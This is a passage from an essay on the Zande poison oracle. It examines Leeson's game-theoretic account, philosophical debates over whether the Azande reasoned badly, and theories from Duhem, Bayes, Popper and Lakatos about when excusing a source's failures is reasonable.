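A private verdict had no legal force in the 1920s, but a man who obtained one would have said that it told him who was bewitching him. Leeson thinks it also gave him a way to end a quarrel. Leeson's theory covers only what he calls low-grade conflicts, such as the jealousies and slights that build up between neighbours and can't be settled in court. He leaves out the rulers' use of the oracle.

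He describes such a conflict as a game. Two neighbours each feel insulted by the other, and each can apologise or refuse. If only one apologises, he gets 0, while the other keeps his pride and gets *y*, a positive number. If both apologise, each gets *y*/2. If both refuse, the quarrel grows and each gets *x*, a negative number.

With *y* = 2 and *x* = −2, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

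| | B apologises | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A apologises** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A refuses** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Each man does better by refusing if the other apologises (2 rather than 1) and by apologising if the other refuses (0 rather than −2). Because they are in the same position, they have no way to tell who should give way. Leeson therefore assumes that each man chooses at random, refusing with the probability *p* that makes the other man's two options equally good. This probability is *y*/(*y* − 2*x*), which here is 2/6, or one third.

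If A apologises, he gets 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.67. If he refuses, he gets 2 with probability 2/3 and −2 otherwise, which also averages 0.67. So each man can expect 0.67 without the oracle. One time in nine, they both refuse and the quarrel gets worse.

Suppose that both men follow the oracle, and that it is equally likely to favour either of them. The man it favours refuses to apologise and gets 2, while the other apologises and gets 0, so each can expect 1 on average. Neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. If the verdict favours A, apologising would get him 1 instead of 2, and if it goes against him, refusing would get him −2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because each man does best by following the shared signal as long as the other does.

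The signal doesn't have to be perfectly fair or contain any information about who is in the wrong. With these numbers, each man is no worse off with the oracle than without it if it favours him at least a third of the time. Leeson points out that an even split works for the widest range of payoffs, and a completed double test comes close to that.

Leeson's theory explains how a random oracle could be useful, but it treats neighbours as more alike than they usually were. In Leeson's game, they need an outside signal because nothing distinguishes them. Zande neighbours often differed in age, rank or wealth, and a rule that the younger man apologises would have ended the quarrel just as efficiently, without killing any chickens. Such a rule would always have favoured the older man, but younger men might have resented it less than Leeson's theory implies, given how much the oracle already favoured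 older men.

Each of the two neighbours could also consult his own oracle, and each could get a verdict that the other was bewitching him. Leeson puts the chance of this at about 6%, because a double test upholds an accusation only a quarter of the time and both men's double tests would have to do so. That figure covers only the first attempt, and a man whose two tests contradicted each other could ask again on another day. If both men kept asking until they had a valid verdict, each would have an even chance of hearing that the other was guilty, and both would hear it a quarter of the time. Leeson says that they could then turn to a third oracle, such as the chief's. So in the hardest cases, the private system he describes depends on the same authority that Evans-Pritchard thought the oracle needed.

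It is also doubtful that a "no" from the oracle ended a quarrel. Leeson assumes that a man whose suspicion proved wrong became friendlier to his neighbour, which counts as an apology. But the man was still ill and still believed in witches, so a verdict of innocence could move the quarrel to another neighbour. After the poison cleared Sueyo, Kisanga went on looking for the sorcerer who had made him sick. Leeson has no figures on whether Azande who used the oracle had fewer or shorter quarrels.

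More basically, the benefit doesn't explain the belief. A man put names to the poison because he thought it knew who was making him ill. Any peace among neighbours that followed was a side effect. Leeson argues that lasting superstitions probably do something useful for the people who hold them, and that their survival is evidence of those people's rationality. But his game starts with two men who already trust the oracle. It shows why they would do well to obey the oracle, but not how they came to believe in it or why they kept believing when it failed.

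Leeson calls this faith "universal and nearly perfect", which is hard to reconcile with Evans-Pritchard's remark that men did not readily accept verdicts against their interests. The game can still work when men have doubts, because a man who thinks the verdict is wrong still does better to apologise if he expects his neighbour to refuse. The custom of blowing water made apologising easier, because the two sides could make peace without agreeing about what had happened. The accuser thought that the witch was withdrawing his witchcraft, while the accused thought that he was showing his innocence.

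This worked because blowing water was only a small burden for the accused. Leeson's theory fits the 1920s fairly well, when a man the oracle named as a killer faced only magic. Evans-Pritchard thought this arrangement gave everyone the satisfaction of avenging their kin and left nobody worse off. Under Gbudwe, a man facing the same accusation could have to make a heavy payment or lose his life, so a random verdict was a much worse way to decide the case.

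## Were the Azande reasoning badly?

Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande reasoned well, although the oracle's answers probably had no connection with the truth. They "reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs", he wrote, but cannot reason outside or against those beliefs because they have no other idiom to think in. Philosophers have argued about this verdict for decades, and Horton (1967) quotes it in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* to support a general theory of traditional thought.

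In a 1935 paper, Evans-Pritchard distinguished logical thinking from scientific thinking. If a pot breaks during firing and people examine it for a flaw in the clay, their thinking is both. If a man falls ill and his family, who believe that witchcraft causes illness, ask an oracle for the witch's name, their thinking is logical but not scientific, because it follows from a false premise. Evans-Pritchard did not conclude that Europeans were cleverer. He believed that rain had physical causes, but he knew little about meteorology and had accepted the idea because everyone around him did, just as people elsewhere grow up accepting that magic can affect the rain.

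By this standard, a Zande who consulted the oracle made no mistake in logic. But Evans-Pritchard also described a case in which Azande seemed to reject a conclusion that followed from their own beliefs.

### One witch in the clan

Azande believed that a male witch passed his witchcraft to all his sons. Evans-Pritchard, in *A bruxaria é um fenômeno orgânico e hereditário*, his first chapter, points out what this should mean for a Zande clan, whose members were related through the male line. Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

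1. Every man who has the witchcraft substance is a witch.
2. A man who has it passes it to all his sons.
3. A man can get it only from his father.
4. All the men of a clan descend from one ancestor through the male line.
5. One man in the clan has the substance.

If this man has the substance, so did his father, his father's father, and so on back to the ancestor. The ancestor passed it to all his sons and they passed it to theirs, so every man in the clan is a witch. Philosophers who discuss the argument often leave out the premise that a man can get the substance only from his father. Without that premise, only the witch's own descendants would have to be witches. Evans-Pritchard did say that a child inherited the substance from one parent alone.

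The argument also works in reverse. If an autopsy found no witchcraft in a man's belly, his ancestor cannot have had any, and the whole clan should be innocent. Everyone in a clan with one proven witch and one clean autopsy would therefore be both a witch and not a witch. Proven witches were common. If each valid verdict was equally likely to be guilty or innocent, a clan in which ten men were accused had about one chance in a thousand of avoiding a guilty verdict.

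According to Evans-Pritchard, Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. In theory they extended witchcraft to the whole clan, but in practice they regarded only the close paternal kin of a known witch as witches. Some clans had a reputation for witchcraft in Gbudwe's time, but nobody thought worse of a man merely for belonging to one.

The Azande had several ways to avoid the conclusion. A convicted man's relatives might say he was a bastard. They reasoned that witchcraft came from the father and that they had none, so he could not be one of them. As evidence, they mentioned relatives whose autopsies had found no witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard heard that they might also beat the man's mother to make her name her lover. Other people probably did not believe this claim of bastardy, but nobody asked for their opinion.

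This argument was self-serving but logically valid, and it relied on the same inheritance rule that had put the relatives under suspicion. Its weak point was the premise that they had no witchcraft themselves.

Azande could also say that a man's witchcraft had stayed cool all his life, in which case he hardly counted as a witch. Every man in a clan could therefore have the substance while few were witches in any way that mattered to their neighbours.

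Usually the problem did not come up, because people asked the oracle only whether a man was bewitching somebody now. A man might still be a witch if the answer was no, but the people asking did not care about that. Evans-Pritchard thought Azande failed to see the contradiction as he did because they had no theoretical interest in the subject and nothing in their lives forced them to think about it.

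Azande did infer that a witch's relatives were witches when it affected them. A sick man did not ask the oracle about his brothers or paternal cousins, because a guilty verdict on one of them would have made him a witch too. Evans-Pritchard heard of only one man whom a kinsman had supposedly bewitched. Azande used the same reasoning when they said that accusing a prince's son would mean calling the king a witch. They could apply the rule from one relative to another, so a general inability to reason about inheritance does not explain why they did not extend it to the whole clan.

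### Did Azande use a different logic?

*Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (French, 2011) reviews the many attempts to explain this. The simplest explanation, that the Azande were illogical, would require them to have been illogical about witchcraft and logical about everything else, as the philosopher David Cooper pointed out in 1975. Most of their conversation was ordinary common sense. Evans-Pritchard also found it easy to use their ideas about witchcraft once he had learned them, and he could hardly have done so if the ideas had not followed from one another.

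Cooper suggested that Azande used a logic in which a statement could be true, false or indeterminate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had applied such a logic to quantum mechanics, for statements that no measurement could test. Cooper thought that Azande regarded the inheritance of witchcraft as similarly untestable. If the inheritance rule is indeterminate, nobody has to accept that the whole clan are witches. He thought this also explained why Azande seemed indifferent to the contradiction.

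Merrilee Salmon replied in 1978 that Cooper had confused claims that people cannot test directly with claims that nobody could ever test. Physicists cannot observe an electron directly either, but they don't conclude that statements about electrons are neither true nor false. She also doubted that indifference was a sign of a third truth value. In Cooper's logic, true counts as 1, indeterminate as ½ and false as 0. "Not" subtracts the value from 1, and "and" takes the lower of two values. The statement "All Azande are witches and not all Azande are witches" can therefore be indeterminate only if each half is. But Azande had seen clean autopsies, so they thought it true that not all Azande were witches, which makes the whole statement false.

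Cooper could answer that only the inheritance rule is indeterminate. But then the third truth value is unnecessary, because even in ordinary logic, someone who is unsure about a premise does not have to accept the conclusion.

Salmon thought that Azande were using ordinary logic. When an argument leads to a conclusion that people know is false, they reject one of its premises. Azande did this when they said that witchcraft might be cool or that it passed only to close relatives. Timm Triplett made a similar case in 1988. Richard Jennings replied the next year that these were individuals' responses, not part of established Zande thought. He argued that people object to contradictions because of the practical trouble they cause. If somebody tells us that it is raining and not raining, we cannot both take an umbrella and leave it at home, but the contradiction about clans caused Azande no such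 difficulty.

Evans-Pritchard's account gives each side some support. He presents cool witchcraft as part of Zande doctrine, and reports that relatives regularly said a witch was a bastard. These sound like established answers, which counts against Jennings. But Evans-Pritchard also says that Azande still extended witchcraft to the whole clan in theory, so they had not given up the rule. He does not record how many people gave each answer, or whether they thought differently about witchcraft afterwards.

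The vengeance system, in which one family's witch was another family's victim, is better evidence that Azande could deal with a contradiction when pressed. Some people told Evans-Pritchard that magic and witchcraft might both have contributed to the same death. The part played by magic allowed one family to end its mourning, and the part played by witchcraft gave the other family a death to avenge. This explanation is consistent, since a witch could presumably be another witch's victim, and it resembles the comparison with two spears. But Evans-Pritchard thought they offered it only as a theoretical possibility because he had raised the objection.

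Another proposal is that Azande did hold contradictory beliefs and used a logic that tolerated them. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction allows someone to prove anything. Suppose that X both is and is not a witch. Since X is a witch, it is true that either X is a witch or termites can fly to the moon. But X is not a witch, so termites can fly to the moon. People with inconsistent beliefs, Azande or not, do not reason like this. Logicians have therefore developed paraconsistent logics, which block the proof. Newton da Costa, Otávio Bueno and French explored applying them to Zande beliefs in the 1990s.

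By 2011 French preferred to say that Azande held these beliefs as incomplete models, which people treat as partly true and can use without working out whether they all fit together. He borrows the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between ordinary factual beliefs and beliefs that people hold without fully understanding them. Most people believe in electricity but could not say exactly what it is, and they might refer a persistent questioner to a physicist. Azande similarly told Evans-Pritchard that witchcraft killed people but that they did not know quite how, and suggested that an older man or a witch-doctor might be able to tell him more.

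This would explain why Azande cared about some contradictions and not others. A contradictory double test left the men unable to act, whereas the contradiction about clans did not stop anyone from acting.

French's account fits the Azande's uncertainty about how witchcraft worked better than it fits their confidence that witchcraft existed. Families demanded compensation, and occasionally a life, because they were sure that a witch had killed someone. French also compares Zande kings with physicists, who know more than the public about the problems in a theory. But Prince Gangura admitted only that the vengeance system had faults, and he had no fuller theory of witchcraft.

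### Witches and heaps

A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain surely cannot turn a heap into something else. Repeating this step enough times "proves" that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Most specialists think something is wrong with it but disagree about what, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*.

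Sorensen (2014) argues in *Zande Sorites* that the inheritance puzzle is a sorites paradox, like the puzzle of how many grains make a heap. Each step from a witch to his close kin seems reasonable, but after enough steps everyone in the clan is a witch. Azande stopped somewhere along the way without saying exactly where, just as English speakers use the word "heap" without setting an exact minimum.

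Sorensen compares the Azande with the logician Gottlob Frege, who gave up some of his deepest commitments when Bertrand Russell showed him an inconsistency in his work, whereas the Azande revised nothing. Sorensen regards this as irrational but not peculiar to the Azande, because people everywhere go on using vague words after hearing the paradox. He thinks Evans-Pritchard missed the resemblance because he did not believe in witches. Presumably Evans-Pritchard saw no facts about who was a witch that the argument could get wrong, so he noticed only that the Azande would not follow it to its conclusion.

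Whether the comparison holds depends on what Azande meant by the inheritance rule. If witchcraft really passed from every father to every son, the last man in the line would be as much a witch as the first, and the argument would be an ordinary proof with an unwelcome conclusion.

In practice, though, being a witch was partly a matter of degree. Azande thought the substance grew with age and that a child had too little to do much harm. They regarded someone as a confirmed witch only if oracles kept naming him or if he had killed somebody. Sorensen's explanation works much better for this everyday idea of a witch, and Azande seem to have used both ideas.

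### Was the oracle a failed hypothesis?

Even if Azande were perfectly logical about clans, their oracle still gave unreliable answers. Evans-Pritchard explained this by saying that scientific ideas agree with objective reality and mystical ideas do not. The British philosopher Peter Winch argued in his 1964 essay *Understanding a Primitive Society* that this comparison made no sense. According to Lukes's *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch began with the difficulty of making a society's institutions intelligible to outsiders when its standards of rationality seem quite different from theirs.

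Winch agreed that people must be able to check their beliefs against something independent of themselves, and that believing something does not make it true. But he argued that what counts as a check depends on the practice. A physicist can test a hypothesis by experiment, but a visitor to the laboratory who knew no physics could not describe the result in the relevant terms. Religious people also distinguish what is real from what is not. In the Book of Job, God rebukes Job for losing sight of God's reality, and Job could not have corrected this mistake with an experiment. Evans-Pritchard claimed that science accords with reality and Zande magic does not. Winch thought this claim required an idea of reality that did not already belong to science, and that Evans-Pritchard had not provided one.

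Winch still thought some magic could be criticised. A Black Mass makes sense only as a perversion of the Christian Mass, so Christians can criticise it using ideas it depends on. He thought astrology might depend on astronomy in a similar way. Zande witchcraft was different because it was an ordinary part of life and did not depend on another system that rejected it.

Winch concluded that Azande used the oracle's answers to decide what to do and did not treat them as hypotheses. He thought their magical rites also expressed an acceptance that much of life was beyond their control, rather as some Christian prayers do. So in his view, a European who pushed Zande beliefs into a contradiction had misunderstood them by treating them as a scientific theory.

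In 1967 Alasdair MacIntyre, whose earlier criticisms Winch had tried to answer in the essay, objected that people do question such beliefs from within their own society. In seventeenth-century Scotland, where belief in witches had been normal, some people began to ask whether witches existed. They had met rival systems of belief and found reasons to choose between them. He thought many Africans were in the same position in the 1960s. MacIntyre later argued that if an English speaker who says "There are no witches" is not denying what a Zande asserts, then "witch" is a bad translation of the Zande word, and Winch needed that translation as much as Evans-Pritchard did.

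Ernest Gellner had already warned, in *Concepts and Society* (1962), against being too charitable to other people's ideas. He argued that an idea may serve a social function because it is confused. The Berbers of Morocco believed that God had chosen certain families as holy. In Gellner's view, these families were holy because other people treated them that way, and the system worked only as long as nobody saw this. An anthropologist who insisted that every belief made good sense in its context would miss how such a system worked. Zande vengeance fits Gellner's warning because secrecy kept families from noticing that their claims conflicted.

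Other critics doubted the comparison with religion. Lerner (2006), in *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society*, argues that Winch portrayed the Azande as more religious than they were because he shared a common assumption that traditional peoples are always pious. Mounce (1973), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, thought that philosophers had stretched Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a "language game", a practice that gives words their meaning. Some had argued that religion was a language game with its own standards of reason, so outsiders could not criticise it. Mounce suspected Wittgenstein would not have agreed.

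Evans-Pritchard's evidence mostly favours the critics. Azande told him that magic must be shown to work before people will use it. They tested suspect packets of poison with the question about spearing the moon, which is not how people treat a prayer. They thought a verdict could be false even after everyone had acted on it, and they blamed bad poison for the conviction of innocent men. They wanted the oracle to tell them the truth about events that had happened independently of the consultation.

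Winch was right that the Azande also wanted decisions from the oracle. An adultery verdict closed the case, and a man with a favourable answer could set out on his journey. But a practice can help people decide and still give them false information. Even if the Azande never thought of the oracle's answers as hypotheses, those answers often implied something about the world, such as that a man would die if he built in a certain place.

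### Polanyi's three supports

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, also compared Zande beliefs with science, but he was mainly interested in how those beliefs survived. In *The Stability of Beliefs* (1952), he identifies three supports for a stable system of belief and finds all three in science.

Polanyi calls one support for such beliefs circularity. People defend each belief by relying on others that they are not questioning at that moment, as the Azande did with witchcraft, magic and oracles. He compares this to a dictionary, which explains any doubtful word using other words. A critic who raises objections one at a time will lose every argument, and each victory makes the believers more confident.

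Even the accused may accept the diviner's verdict. Polanyi retells an explorer's story about two men in southern Africa who went to gather honey. One found four trees full of honey and the other found only one. A lion then killed the luckier man, and a diviner announced that his jealous companion had turned into the lion. The companion denied it but confessed after a poison ordeal went against him. Polanyi thinks he was persuaded because he too believed that such deaths could not be accidental. But the explorer also mentions torture, which is a simpler explanation for the confession.

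A reserve of ready-made explanations for difficult cases, such as the eight excuses for the poison, also supports the belief. Polanyi calls these explanations epicyclical, after the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to fit the observations. His scientific example is Svante Arrhenius's theory that acids and salts partly split into charged particles in water. Arrhenius's law for how much of a substance would split worked for weak acids such as vinegar but failed badly for common salt and sulphuric acid. For more than thirty years, chemists measured these failures and printed them in textbooks as "anomalies of strong electrolytes" without doubting the law. Polanyi remembered his amazement when, in about 1919, he first heard someone suggest that the law might be wrong.

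The remaining support stops a rival idea from developing. A new idea usually needs many facts in its favour, but people dismiss each one because they do not yet have the idea that would make it important. Polanyi calls this suppressed nucleation, a term from chemistry, where a crystal cannot grow until a first tiny piece has formed. Evans-Pritchard asked Azande what would happen if they gave a fowl *benge* without speaking to the poison. They did not know and were not interested, since nobody would waste good poison like that. If the bird had died, they would have said the *benge* was bad.

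Polanyi compares this with chemists' treatment of H. B. Baker, who reported from 1894 onwards that extreme drying could stop some normally rapid chemical reactions. Baker sometimes dried his samples for up to three years, so when other chemists failed to get his results, people could say their samples had not been dry enough. Many chemists took the effect seriously until about 1930, then lost interest because it no longer fitted what they believed about chemical reactions, though nobody had disproved it. Polanyi thought they were probably right, but they had ignored Baker's evidence much as Azande ignored Evans-Pritchard's suggestion.

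He concluded that science and magic owe their stability to similar causes. He still thought science was more often right about which facts to ignore, but he did not believe anyone could fully justify preferring science without declaring a personal commitment to it.

His examples show that scientists also make excuses and refuse to test ideas they find absurd. They support his claim about personal commitment less well, because they reveal a practical difference that someone with no loyalty to science could observe. Chemists measured the failures of Arrhenius's law and published them in tables. They adopted another theory, based on the electrical forces between the particles, when it accounted for those failures. The Azande had no such tables of the oracle's failures for a better theory to explain.

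### Closed and open thought

Horton thought the important difference was whether people knew of alternatives. He had worked among the Kalabari of Nigeria and argued that African religious ideas were theories, much like scientific ones, because people used them to explain and predict events. But in what he called closed societies, people had no developed awareness of alternatives to their established theories, so giving one up meant facing chaos. When a missionary told an Ijo man to throw away his gods, the man asked whether the missionary's God really wanted people to climb to the top of a palm tree and then let go.

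In an open society, people know that their present theories replaced earlier ones and may be replaced in turn. Horton admitted that scientists also protect their theories, sometimes by blaming a failed experiment on dirty apparatus. But he said they keep track of a theory's successes and failures, and turn against it when the failures mount up. In the societies he called closed, nobody tried to work out how often a diviner's remedies succeeded.

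Horton also explained why such societies needed divination. The Kalabari believed that four kinds of spirits caused disease: heroes, ancestors, water-spirits and medicine-spirits. Each kind had its own reasons for attacking people, but the resulting illnesses were much the same, so nobody could work out the cause from the symptoms. A sick man needed a diviner to tell him which spirit to approach. The similarity also meant that if an offering to an ancestor failed, a diviner could say that a water-spirit had been responsible, so no failed cure counted against the theory.

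This fits the Azande well. Almost any neighbour might be behind an illness, and people could not tell which one from the symptoms. If they had believed that each witch caused a different symptom, they would not have needed the poison oracle, but they would soon have found out they were wrong.

Horton's picture of closed thought is less convincing. By the 1920s Azande knew that British courts rejected witchcraft, and Evans-Pritchard had argued with many of them about it. A few people told him that the vengeance system did not make sense. Azande also seem to have been less afraid of criticism than Horton's theory implies, since they often responded to Evans-Pritchard's objections with pity or indifference. Belief in inherited witchcraft later gave way to fear of other kinds of magic, without the chaos that Horton's Ijo man expected. People may therefore find it easier to replace one theory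 of this kind with another than to do without them.

When the anthropologist Peter Geschiere reread Evans-Pritchard's book after fifty-five years, he was surprised by how orderly Zande witchcraft seemed in it. Recent studies of witchcraft elsewhere emphasise uncertainty and how easily such beliefs adapt to modern life. Evans-Pritchard wanted to counter European prejudice by showing that the Azande had coherent ideas, so he may have made their beliefs look more like a closed system than they were.

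Evens goes further and argues that Zande witchcraft was, in a limited sense, open, because it kept open a moral question about misfortune that Europeans close when they call it chance. He starts from a telephone call in which his teacher, the anthropologist Max Gluckman, said that his dentures had broken. Gluckman asked why this had happened to him just then, and why he would put it down to chance and not to witchcraft. Azande asked the first question about a fallen granary. Evens's argument is a reasonable defence of asking that question, but it does not make the oracle any better at identifying the person responsible.

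Horton later changed his theory. French reports that by 1982 he saw competition between theories as the important feature of science. He also gave up his sharp division between everyday and theoretical beliefs. He now thought that people everywhere share a "primary theory" of ordinary solid objects, and that cultures differ mainly in their "secondary theory" of hidden causes. A Zande and an Englishman would agree that the fowl was dead but disagree about what had killed it.

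The new emphasis on competition fits the Azande better. They knew that Europeans had other ideas, but they had little reason to compare those ideas with their own as rival explanations of the same events. When a district commissioner refused to hear a witchcraft case, for example, he did not tell the family who had killed their son.

### What "reasoning badly" could mean

Better records could settle some of these disputes. Salmon and Jennings disagree partly about what Azande did when somebody showed them the contradiction, so it would help to know whether the people who gave Evans-Pritchard an answer still accepted it a month later. Winch and his critics disagree partly about whether Azande cared if the oracle was accurate, and Horton's original theory depends on how much Azande knew about other ways of thinking.

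But even complete records would leave a disagreement about what "rational" means. Suppose a man draws only valid conclusions from what his parents taught him but never checks whether any of it is true. Evans-Pritchard would have called his thinking logical. Someone who expects a rational person to look for evidence against his beliefs could agree with Evans-Pritchard about everything the man had thought or done and still say that he reasons badly.

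The answer also depends on whether we judge one person or a whole society. A Zande householder could check few verdicts and lived among people who all trusted *benge*, so his own trust in it was fairly reasonable. The Azande as a society reasoned worse, because nobody brought together the failures that individuals noticed. Evans-Pritchard had not checked the causes of rain himself either, but other people in his society had.

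## When is it reasonable to excuse a source's failures?

A chemist who gets an impossible result usually suspects a dirty flask before she doubts chemical theory, and she is usually right. A Zande who blamed a false verdict on witchcraft rather than on the oracle was reasoning in much the same way. So it is reasonable to excuse a source's failure once. It is harder to say how often someone can do so, and which kinds of excuse are acceptable.

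### What a failed prediction refutes

Around the beginning of the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. The claim that the poison oracle knows who is a witch does not by itself imply anything about what a particular fowl will do. A Zande also had to assume that the poison was sound, that the operator had kept the taboos and that no witch was interfering. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, at least one of these beliefs must be false, but in Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

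One of Duhem's examples was the dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. When Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, many physicists thought his experiment had refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that it had refuted only the set of assumptions used by Newton and his followers as a whole. A physicist who cared enough about the particle theory could have kept it and changed an assumption about how water acts on the particles.

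The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this argument to all beliefs in 1951, and it is now known as the Duhem–Quine thesis. Suppose you believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but you see none. You may be wrong about the houses, or you may be on another street. Quine thought you could keep any belief if you changed enough of the others. But he thought some changes were more sensible than others, and he expected people to change as little as possible, starting with their least central beliefs. A Zande could give up one packet of poison with little change to their other beliefs, but giving up the oracle would have meant rethinking illness, vengeance and the old law.

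### How much blame should the witch get?

Duhem and Quine don't say how much blame each assumption deserves. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, answers this with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change the strength of a belief. For each possible explanation, you multiply how probable you thought it was beforehand by how probable it made what you then saw. You then divide each result by the sum of all the results to get how strongly you should now believe that explanation.

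Suppose a believer is 95% sure that the oracle works, but thinks that witchcraft disturbs 20% of sessions. The oracle gives a wrong answer 1% of the time if it works and is undisturbed, and half the time if it is disturbed or useless. The table divides 10,000 imaginary sessions, with one question each, according to his beliefs.

| Explanation | Sessions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle works and nothing disturbs it | 7,600 | 76 |
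| The oracle works but witchcraft disturbs it | 1,900 | 950 |
| The oracle is useless | 500 | 250 |

Now he gets a wrong answer. Of the 1,276 wrong answers in the table, 1,026 come from a working oracle, so his trust in the oracle should fall from 95% to 80%. In 950 of the 1,276, a witch disturbed a working oracle, so his belief that this happened should rise from 19% to 74%. He can therefore reasonably blame a witch and go on trusting the oracle.

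The result depends on what he believed beforehand. If he had thought that witchcraft disturbed only 1% of sessions, the same error would have cut his trust to 36%. If he had started with 50% trust in the oracle, it would have fallen to 18%. Two people who see the same bird die can therefore reasonably draw very different conclusions.

Gershman gives a simpler formula, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. It assumes that a working, undisturbed oracle never makes a mistake and that the other explanations fit the error equally well. If *T* is the believer's trust before the error, and *u* is the chance that a working oracle is undisturbed, his trust afterwards should be

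*T* × (1 − *u*) / (1 − *uT*).

With *T* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.8, this comes to 79%, slightly below the table's figure because the formula leaves out the 1% of ordinary mistakes. The fraction is below one unless *T* is exactly 1 or *u* is 0. Each error therefore lowers the believer's trust in the oracle, even when he has a good excuse for it, unless he was already certain of the oracle or expected every session to be disturbed.

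Gershman argues that an excuse protects a belief best when people consider only a few possible causes and expect each cause to produce its effect almost every time. He cites an experiment in which four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that it was unreliable. Azande also looked for a culprit behind events that a statistician would attribute to chance. If a believer thinks that a witch who interferes with the oracle always makes it give a false answer, rather than half the time, one error reduces his trust only to 89%.

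### Ten answers instead of one

Suppose he now looks back over ten sessions and finds that the oracle was wrong in five. He still thinks that witchcraft disturbs 20% of sessions, so he should expect a working oracle to be wrong 10.8% of the time. A working oracle would make exactly five mistakes in ten sessions about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 25% for a useless one.

He started with odds of 19 to 1 in the oracle's favour. Each right answer multiplies those odds by about 1.8, and each wrong answer divides them by about 4.6. After five of each, in any order, the odds are about 6 to 1 against the oracle, and his trust should be about 14%. If witches always made the oracle answer wrongly, his trust would fall more slowly, but ten errors in twenty answers would still reduce it to 23%.

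Azande could have made a count like this without waiting for a prediction to fail, because one answer in every contradictory double test must be wrong. If a disturbance affects both birds in a test, the believer should expect a working oracle to contradict itself about 12% of the time. Five contradictions in ten double tests, about the rate Evans-Pritchard reported, should therefore reduce his trust to about 18%.

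He can avoid this conclusion in two ways. He can forget each error before the next one, so that his trust falls from 95% to 80% and recovers each time. Or he can decide that witches interfere more often than he had thought. The next table shows how five errors in ten answers affect his trust if he allows for more disturbance.

| Sessions he thinks witches disturb | Errors expected from a working oracle | Trust after five errors in ten |
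|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% |
| 50% | 26% | 83% |
| 80% | 40% | 94% |
| 100% | 50% | 95% |

He can reasonably raise the estimate a little, since he may have underestimated the witches. But if he raises it enough to explain every error, no number of errors can count against the oracle. In the bottom row, a working oracle produces the same results as a useless one. He can keep his 95% trust in the oracle, but its next answer has only an even chance of being right, so he no longer has any reason to consult it.

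### What makes an excuse good

In *Science*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Adler immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had interpreted all the earlier cases in the same way, so they showed only that the theory could be applied to any case.

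Popper thought people could always rescue a theory by adding an assumption after a failure, but that this made the theory less scientific. Anyone who wants real support for a theory has to say beforehand which observations would refute it. A believer in the oracle would have to decide how often it is disturbed before counting its errors.

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper proposes that scientists accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole theory easier to test. He allows an exception for small, harmless excuses, such as dismissing a measurement nobody can repeat as a mistake. This exception would have let a Zande excuse one strange verdict, but not failures in half of all double tests.

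The discovery of Neptune shows what Popper had in mind. After astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781, they found that it did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity implied. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet could explain the difference. They had invented the planet to excuse the theory's failure, but as Worrall (2003) points out in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, it also had consequences beyond Uranus. The planet had to have roughly a certain mass and orbit, and anyone with a good telescope could look for it. Astronomers found it in 1846.

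Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory. He proposed a planet called Vulcan, closer to the sun. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. There was no such planet, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without one. Le Verrier had good reason to propose Vulcan because it was as testable as Neptune, but the prediction failed. Testability alone therefore cannot justify keeping an excuse.

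Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked in Popper's department in London, thought that whether it is reasonable to excuse a theory's failures depends partly on whether its new predictions succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought that scientists rightly protect a theory's central claims, its "hard core", by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. He judged the series of adjustments as a whole. He called a research programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new and surprising predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they predict nothing new or the new predictions keep failing. He thought Marxism had degenerated because its followers explained each failed prediction, but always after the event.

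Respectable scientists also make excuses, as Lakatos showed with an imaginary story, quoted on the website MantlePlumes, about a planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian blames an unseen planet, then a cloud that hides it, and then a magnetic field that disturbed the satellite sent to find the cloud. Finding any of these would have been a triumph for Newton's theory. When none turns up, somebody thinks of another excuse or everybody forgets the matter. An owner who threw away one packet of poison after another was in a similar position, except that finding a good packet would not have shown what was wrong with the others.

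Popper's rule and Lakatos's standard both have problems. Popper never managed to define what it means for a theory to rule out more than before. The obvious definition, that the new theory has all the consequences of the old one and some extra, fails in the case of Neptune. Astronomers assumed there were seven planets before its discovery and eight afterwards, so the new version contradicted the old one instead of adding to it. Worrall credits the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum with showing in 1976 that this difficulty defeats Popper's main definitions. Worrall still thinks the intuition behind them is sound, and the Neptune case suggests that he is right.

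Lakatos's standard has no time limit. If the Earth moves round the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Nobody detected this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. His followers could say it was too small to see, and in 1838 better instruments proved them right. A critic who insisted on results within a hundred years would have rejected a true theory.

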